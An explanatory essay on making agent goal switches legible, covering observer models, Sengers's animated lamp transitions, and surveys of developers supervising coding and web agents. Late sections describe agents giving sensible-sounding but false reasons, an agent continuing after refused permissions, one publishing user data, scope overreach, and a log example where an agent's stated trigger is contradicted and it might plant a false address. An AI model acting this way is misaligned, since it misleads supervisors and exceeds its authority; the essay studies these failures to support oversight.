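The switch is also harder to read if the agent has signaled its first goal early. Suppose an observer assumes a 10% chance per step that the agent switches goals. After two steps up, the agent's first step down makes her only 76% sure that it is heading for B, compared with 98% if its first two steps were to the right. A designer may therefore want an agent to signal early only when it is unlikely to switch goals.

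### Observers differ

Each of these calculations needs a correct model of the observer. The agent has to know which goals she considers possible, what she thinks it can do, and which ways of reaching a goal she would consider efficient.

A small error in this model can reverse the best choice. Suppose the observer on the open grid also considers a third goal, C, at (0, 4), directly above the start, and thinks all three are equally likely. The agent doesn't know this and goes up to show that it wants A. The observer now gives C a 65% chance and A only 34%. If the agent had gone right, she would have given A a 49% chance.

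Dragan and Srinivasa ran into this problem with HERB. To find out why the straight reach hadn't matched people's expectations, they asked five people with no technical background how the robot would reach for the object, and got five different explanations. One thought the robot's hand was so big that it would knock over the other object unless it came from the right. Another also expected it to come from the right, but because a robot would be more careful than a human. The third thought it would move one joint at a time, the fourth that it would grasp the bottle from above, and the fifth that it would push against the other object for support.

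People who know a task well can disagree about how to do it. Kulkarni and colleagues asked 20 licensed drivers how a self-driving car should behave. All of them wanted it to signal before changing lanes, but 11 said it needn't signal when it merely starts to swerve from the centre of its lane. They also disagreed about whether the car must always move over for a parked emergency vehicle or only when possible. The researchers left both rules out of their model of the observer, so the model described what most drivers agreed on and the car had no guidance where a particular passenger might be surprised.

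For this reason, Chakraborti and colleagues doubt that a model learned from a crowd will work well for an individual. They also note that most research assumes observers reason perfectly, although a real observer might fail to spot the best plan. An observer's inferences also depend on what she can see. She can't tell that an agent is heading for an apple outside her view, so the agent built by Fukuchi and colleagues estimated how it looked from her position.

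An agent and its observer could learn about each other over time. Chakraborti and colleagues suspect that explicable behaviour becomes less important as people get used to an agent's quirks. Legibility would still matter, since even someone who understands a robot perfectly may not know which of two cups it is about to pick up. *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, a doctoral thesis (Dragan, 2015), provides some evidence that predictable and legible motion helps when people work with a robot. Such motion improved performance on a shared physical task and made people trust the robot more or feel more comfortable.

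### Language-model agents

Little work from 2025 or 2026 seems to apply these measures to language-model agents. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) deals with conventional planning software. It repeats a point from earlier work by MacNally and colleagues, that a planner can keep making its plans more legible by making them less efficient, so it nearly always has to balance the two.

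Some of the measures would be easy to apply to AI agents. If a user can say what eight of an agent's ten commands are for, the run has an explicability of 0.8 by Zhang and colleagues' measure. An agent with two files to edit could start with the one that makes its purpose obvious, much as going up first does on the grid.

The observer of an agent repairing a program would be harder to model than the observer of a moving dot, because people broadly agree that a dot should move in a straight line but agree much less about how to repair a program. An experienced developer might expect the agent to run the tests before it changes anything, while a beginner might wonder why it hasn't started the repair.

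Language models could perhaps stand in for the observer. In *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026), a model infers an agent's goal from its actions in block-stacking problems. In one case, the agent had made a single move that fitted every goal equally well, and the model rated them all equally likely. An agent could show its next few steps to such a model and choose another order if the model guessed the wrong goal. This would help only if the model misread the same steps that the observer would, and it might not, because a model can infer the goal from commands that the observer doesn't understand.

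## Showing the reason at the moment of the switch

When the robot leaves two forks on the table and drives off with the vacuum hose, people can see its new goal but not why it dropped the old one. It could show the reason by first turning its camera to the dirty floor for a second or two. A transition is a short behaviour like this, between two activities, that shows why the agent is switching. It doesn't speed up either job, so a planner that minimised only time would leave it out.

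Sengers concluded that characters assembled from separate activities change abruptly and confuse people, so she made transitions central to the Expressivator, a system for building animated characters. In a 1999 paper, she noted that designers typically tried to make agents understandable by adding an explanation system afterwards, often with disappointing results. She wanted instead to plan for the audience from the start.

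### A lamp in a junkyard

The Expressivator's main character is the Patient, a discarded lamp in a fenced virtual junkyard. A second character, the Overseer, guards the lamp and repeatedly punishes it by turning it off. In her doctoral thesis, *Anti-Boxology*, Sengers (1998) explains that the user plays an auditor whose job is to make sure the Overseer intervenes often enough.

The system builds the lamp's behaviour from units that a viewer should recognise. The smallest is a sign, a few movements that people are likely to interpret in a particular way. A movement's meaning depends on the circumstances. If the lamp moves its head, for example, it may be nodding or shaking a bulb that has gone out.

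Signs combine into low-level signifiers, such as sighing or looking around curiously. These combine into high-level signifiers, such as exploring the junkyard or moping by the fence. A signifier is therefore an activity in the sense used so far, except that the designer decides in advance how the observer should interpret it.

Showing the reason for a switch can mean dividing up a task differently. Sengers had earlier programmed a character to play Follow the Leader, with one unit to copy jumps, another to copy squashes and a third to catch up when the character fell behind. It followed the leader reliably, but viewers couldn't tell when it was watching and when it was copying. For the Expressivator, she proposed dividing the game into watching, copying and catching up.

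People also need time to recognise an activity. When the lamp bangs its head on the ground, a viewer has to see several blows before she realises what it is doing. The program therefore waits until she has probably understood before recording that the lamp has communicated the activity. The program can use this record, which serves as a very simple model of the observer, when it runs later activities.

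### From trigger to performance

Suppose the lamp is exploring when the Overseer approaches. A transition trigger, a small program that runs in the background, checks what the lamp is doing and what is happening around it. When its conditions hold, it stores in memory the activity to end, the activity to start, and a label for the reason, such as "afraid_of_overseer".

A second program, called a transition daemon, checks the memory for that label and chooses a way to act out the reason. Normally the lamp whirls to face the Overseer and cowers. If its light is out, it can't see, so it turns frantically as if trying to find the Overseer. Separating the trigger from the daemon lets the designer express one reason in several ways.

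The daemon also needs some control over other activities. In an ordinary behaviour-based agent, each activity has no information about what came before it. The Expressivator adds metalevel controls, which let one activity detect what else is running, start or delete other activities, change their settings or stop them from moving the body. A transition can therefore end the old activity, show the reason for the switch and then adjust the new activity to match. For example, if the Overseer has forced the lamp to do an unpleasant job, the lamp can keep glancing at the Overseer in annoyance while it works.

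### The lamp starts exercising

In Sengers's most detailed example, the lamp is reading a schedule of daily activities on the fence. The Overseer comes over, changes the time to 10:00 and makes the lamp exercise, which is the activity for that hour.

Without a transition, the lamp starts exercising as soon as it senses the Overseer. Sengers points out that this reaction is fast and correct but perplexing. The viewer sees only a lamp that stops reading and begins to bob up and down. To understand why, the viewer has to work out that the lamp has noticed the Overseer, that the Overseer enforces the schedule, and that the schedule now calls for exercise.

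With the transition, the lamp takes longer:

| What the lamp does | What a viewer can infer |
|---|---|
| Glances at the Overseer and returns to reading | It hasn't really taken in who is there |
| Gives a start and looks back | Now it has |
| Checks the time, then the schedule | It is finding out what it should be doing |
| Whirls round and exercises frantically, facing the Overseer | It is exercising because of the Overseer |
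| Slows down as the Overseer leaves | It never wanted to exercise |

The first glance works only because the viewer has already seen the lamp react to the Overseer with terror. In an opening scene, the same glance could mean the lamp didn't care. The pause also delays the new activity, which is harmless in a story but would do harm in a kitchen where milk is boiling over.

In another scene, the Overseer kills the lamp with a death ray. Without a transition, the lamp trembles, as it has for most of the story, and one viewer mistook the death ray for an X-ray machine. With the transition, the lamp slowly looks up at the death ray, turns to the viewer, trembles, and then repeats the sequence. Sengers says that people who saw this version understood better what was happening and felt far more pity.

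### Why smoothing over the change failed

Sengers first intended transitions to hide the changes from one activity to the next. She programmed several ways to blend one movement into another, but found that many didn't make the lamp easier to understand. A viewer who doesn't notice that the activity has changed can't learn why it changed.

Observers also take in more of the scene just after an event boundary, so a good time for an agent to show its reason is after the old activity has visibly stopped and before the new one begins.

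Writing the transitions also improved the lamp's design. Sengers often wanted the lamp to change activity but found she had no idea why it should. Because she had to supply a reason, she removed or repaired these switches, which reduced the lamp's real as well as perceived incoherence.

### Forty transitions instead of hundreds

A designer may not have to write a transition for every possible switch. The lamp had 8 high-level activities and 16 low-level ones, which would allow more than 500 switches if treated as a single list. Sengers wrote 15 transitions for the high-level activities and 25 for the low-level ones.

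Much of the reduction in transitions comes from grouping activities into two levels. A low-level activity needs transitions only to others in its group, because transitions between groups cover the rest. A single list of 100 low-level activities has 100 × 99 = 9,900 possible transitions. Ten groups of ten have 10 × 10 × 9 = 900 within groups and 10 × 9 = 90 between them.

Sengers also wrote general transitions that could lead from any activity to a particular one, and adjusted them where they looked wrong. For example, the lamp sighed slowly but looked around in quick glances, so she added one slow look between the two. Many of the remaining switches made no sense for the character. A fuller design that she never implemented had 27 high-level transitions, fewer than half of those possible.

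A language-model agent doesn't have a fixed list of activities, so nobody could write its transitions in advance. It would need a general template to fill in at each switch.

### What becomes of the old activity

An observer who understands why an agent has switched may still not know whether it will come back. In Hap, the programming language on which Sengers built the Expressivator, an interrupted activity became dormant and started again when the more urgent one ended. This worked for short interruptions, but after a long one the agent could abruptly return to an activity that no longer mattered.

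The Overseer, which Sengers programmed in Hap, had this fault. It would interrupt a patrol to deal with the lamp, then later resume walking to the same arbitrary spot. The dormant patrol activity had no record of the interruption.

The Expressivator instead deletes the old activity by default, and has a special transition for interruptions after which the lamp should resume it. The designer therefore has to decide at each switch whether the agent is abandoning a task or suspending it. If the agent showed which it was doing, an observer could also tell a change of mind from a detour without waiting to see whether it resumed the task.

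### Poor animation and no user test

Sengers acknowledges that the movements in the lamp's transitions were often unclear, and a transition fails if people misread them. With an animation editor, she made a convincing head-banging sequence in about five minutes. Getting the agent itself to perform it took days, because her program sent general commands to the body and couldn't control their exact timing. The lamp sometimes seemed to be nodding or having a seizure. Even in the finished version, viewers didn't always realise that the lamp was trying to fix its light.

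In *Phoebe Sengers responds in turn*, a reply to critics, Sengers (2004) conceded a different shortcoming. She had chosen every activity and transition beforehand, so she was serving "prepackaged narrative" that left the audience little room for interpretation. She contrasted the lamp with Petit Mal, a robotic artwork by Simon Penny that mainly moves around and avoids obstacles, yet is interpreted in many different ways. This openness may be a virtue in an artwork, but the supervisor of a working agent wants to know which interpretation is right.

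Sengers designed a user study with a colleague's help but never ran it, because it turned out to be beyond the scope of the thesis. Her evidence that transitions make the lamp seem more alive is anecdotal and comes from demonstrations she gave herself.

She did propose a test in which people would use the lamp with or without transitions and say aloud what they thought it was doing and why. Researchers would then compare their answers with what the designer had intended. That would be a good start, but transitions also give viewers more time and draw their attention to important objects. A third version, with pauses of the same length but no reasons, would show whether the reasons themselves helped.

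The earlier experiments with robots that announced a stretch or a malfunction don't show whether the announcement made a difference, because neither included a robot that did the same thing silently.

### Watching an agent use a website

A computer-using agent can state its reasons in words, so it doesn't have to make a gesture such as a sigh recognizable, but it can easily give too many reasons.

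In *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents*, Liang, Barik and colleagues (2026) asked 14 people at a large technology company to design an agent for a coffee chain's website and try it out. They could have the agent show the name of each action, a description of it, the reasoning behind it, or any combination of these. They could also have it highlight the next button or link for five seconds before using it. Only two had used such agents before, although all used generative AI at least weekly.

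One participant chose to display only the names of actions and asked the agent to recommend items with oat milk. The agent opened the pages of the menu one category at a time. This was a reasonable way to search, but nothing on the screen showed that the page changes were all part of one activity. The participant couldn't work out the strategy from the names and so couldn't tell whether the agent was working correctly.

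Another participant made the agent display as much as possible about every action, and found that it produced far too much text. One participant found that the highlighting made the agent really easy to follow, while another turned it off to avoid overloading the user.

Timing also mattered. One participant found the agent's reasoning helpful after a decision, but while the agent stayed on a page, the participant couldn't tell whether it was still deciding what to get or had already chosen and was waiting for the page to load. A message that the agent was waiting for a page would have made this clear without explaining how it chose a drink.

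These participants were designing agents, and several said they wanted more detail than they would show a customer. The study is therefore better evidence of what can confuse an observer than of how much information ordinary users need. It also didn't test whether some displays helped people understand the agent better than others.

### What developers say they understand

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 others for *Let the Agent Do It?* In the survey, 73.0% said they fully understood how their agents behaved, 24.3% said partially, and 0.9% said not at all. Yet 62.6% expressed doubts about actions that agents claimed to be taking.

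The percentages correspond to 84 and 72 people out of 115, so at least 41 people both claimed full understanding and had doubts. These answers can be consistent, because someone who knows how an agent works may distrust its statements for that very reason. One respondent reported having doubts despite understanding the technical setup.

Respondents rated their own understanding, and nobody tested it. Almost half of the people interviewed, who could answer in their own words, described their understanding as partial or absent. The 62.6% figure doesn't show how often people had doubts or whether the agents had done what they claimed. Salerno and colleagues recruited through professional contacts, social media and online forums, so the sample may overrepresent people with strong opinions about agents.

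The interviews suggest that people trust an agent's work when they can inspect it. One developer steps in when an agent claims to have done something but doesn't show the changes. Another finds it hard to understand what happened from the final result alone. In the survey, 73.9% of respondents reviewed an agent's changes by hand and 67.0% checked its reasoning or logs.

But 42.1% of those who answered a later question said they sometimes cut short or skipped the reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. Showing them more of it would probably not help. An agent that explained only its switches would give them much less to read.

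### When people step in

Of the 107 people who answered the survey's questions about permissions and oversight, 69.2% said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents when necessary. Respondents selected the methods they use, so someone who stopped an agent twice last year could truthfully choose this one. The figure therefore doesn't necessarily conflict with the earlier finding that developers rarely monitor agents live. In the same group, 52.3% said they check the result at the end, and 40.2% said they let the agent run with little monitoring.

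Important or risky work made 70.1% of people pay more attention to an agent, while 31.8% paid less once the agent had proved reliable. A deadline can override both effects. One developer said that with three hours left to deliver something, he wouldn't read anything the agent wrote.

The survey also asked about permission requests, in which an agent asks before it acts. Of the respondents, 63.6% said they scrutinized unexpected requests more closely, and 67.3% said they were less likely to approve a request that didn't fit the task. An abrupt switch can look both unexpected and unrelated to the task, so people who notice one have two reasons to intervene.

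Showing the reason for a switch should prevent some false alarms. A user who sees an agent suddenly go from repairing a program to installing a package is less likely to stop it if she knows the program can't run without that package. But the same explanation could also persuade her to leave a faulty agent running, and she would then miss a real fault.

### Can a good reason hide a fault?

In the Expressivator, the daemon acts out the same label that causes the switch. Unless the designer has made a mistake, the lamp can't switch because of the schedule and then act afraid of the Overseer.

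Even so, part of the performance is staged for the viewer. The program must already have detected the Overseer when the lamp glances over and goes back to reading. The slow realisation that follows shows the right cause for the switch but gives a false impression of when the detection happened.

Sengers had more trouble with the lamp's fear. At first, a number representing fear rose whenever the Overseer was near, even if the lamp showed no reaction, so the lamp's later fearful behaviour seemed to have no cause. She changed the program so that the number rose only when the lamp visibly reacted. She thought this was dubious psychology, but it kept the lamp's internal state consistent with what viewers had seen.

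A language-model agent has no such built-in link. The model writes its reason the same way it writes everything else, and it can produce a sensible explanation for almost any action. A reason written before the action may influence it, because the model continues from the text it has already written, but a reason written afterwards can't. Either way, the action may also depend on something the reason leaves out, such as an instruction hidden in a web page. Salerno and colleagues note that the reasoning an agent displays isn't necessarily all of the model's reasoning, although they cite work suggesting that it can still help people monitor the agent.

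A reason should reassure a supervisor less the more easily a faulty agent could have given one. Suppose that 5% of odd-looking switches come from faults, and that the agent gives a sensible reason for 95% of its sound switches. The supervisor can check the reason against a record of what happened. When a switch comes with a reason, suppose the record supports that reason 98% of the time if the switch is sound, but only 30% of the time if it is faulty. The table shows the probability of a fault for two kinds of agent.

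| What the supervisor knows | Gives a sensible reason for 20% of faulty switches | Gives a sensible reason for 90% of faulty switches |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has given a sensible reason | 1.1% | 4.7% |
| The record supports it | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| The record contradicts it | 28% | 64% |

The numbers are invented, but they show why fluency is a problem. If an agent can give a sensible reason for nearly all its faulty switches, hearing one barely changes the original 5%. Checking the reason is much more informative, because a contradiction would take either agent well past the 10% threshold for stopping in the earlier example.

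### Checking a reason against the record

The record has to come from a source other than the model's own account, such as a harness that saves each command and its output. If the agent says it left its work because a test failed, the supervisor can then check the test's output.

Some of the people Salerno and colleagues interviewed had lacked such a record when they needed it. One had refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking but carried on working. He suspected it had found a way round his refusals, but it might equally have found a permitted way to do the job, and he couldn't tell which. Another said that in one case the reasoning disappeared from the screen once the final answer arrived. In the survey, 57.9% wanted lasting information or logs they could consult later.

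A record can confirm that an agent's stated reason is true without showing that it caused the switch. Suppose an agent says it abandoned a search because the website was slow, and the record confirms that one page took 40 seconds to load. The agent might have left even if the page had loaded quickly. An engineer who has saved the agent's context could replace the slow page with a fast one and run the step again many times. If the agent still leaves in most runs, slowness wasn't the main cause. This test takes too long for a supervisor watching the agent work, but it would be worthwhile for a switch that keeps recurring.

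A true reason also doesn't make an action acceptable, so a supervisor still has to ask whether she wanted it done. The agent that published its user's data to obtain a link for a citation had a real reason, and the record would have supported it. Salerno and colleagues describe milder cases, such as an agent that had access to a whole workspace and changed projects besides the one its user had named.

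She may be too tired to ask. Salerno and colleagues cite a report that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 93% of its permission prompts. They also cite a study by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Most of the actions that overstepped the agent's authority had a person's explicit approval.

Software could check some of the reasons an agent gives. Ordinary code can compare "the tests failed" with the test results and alert the supervisor only when they disagree. It couldn't check a vaguer reason such as "this seemed more promising", so an agent should name a specific event whenever it can.

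### One log, written twice

Suppose a user asks an agent to correct the due dates in an invoicing program. A bare log of its actions might look like this:

1. Open the invoice code
2. Edit the due-date rule
3. Run the tests
4. Open the list of required packages
5. Search the web for a calendar package
6. Install an older version of the calendar package
7. Run the tests
8. Edit the due-date rule
9. Open the customer list

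The agent seems to wander off at the fourth action, come back at the seventh and wander off again at the ninth. The second version has the same actions, plus a note at each switch giving the event that triggered it, the task the agent is suspending and the condition for returning to that task.

| Actions | Note at the switch |
|---|---|
| 1–3. Open the invoice code, edit the due-date rule, run the tests | |
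| 4–7. Open the list of packages, search the web, install an older calendar package, run the tests | **Trigger:** the tests couldn't start because the calendar package didn't load (output of action 3). **Suspended:** correcting the due dates; the new rule is untested. **Return when:** the tests start. |
| 8. Edit the due-date rule | **Trigger:** the tests started, and one failed (output of action 7). **Suspended:** nothing; the package now loads. **Resumed:** correcting the due dates. |
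| 9. Open the customer list | **Trigger:** the failed test needs a customer with a foreign address (output of action 7). **Suspended:** correcting the due dates. **Return when:** the customer list contains one. |

The user can see from the first note that the four puzzling actions are part of one errand, and when that errand should end. If the agent were still reading about calendar packages after the tests had started, she would know something was wrong.

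The last note sounds just as sensible, but when the user opens the output of action 7, she finds that the failed test involved an invoice dated 29 February, not an address. The return condition is also worrying, because the agent could meet it by adding a false address to a real customer's record. She stops the agent before it edits the list.
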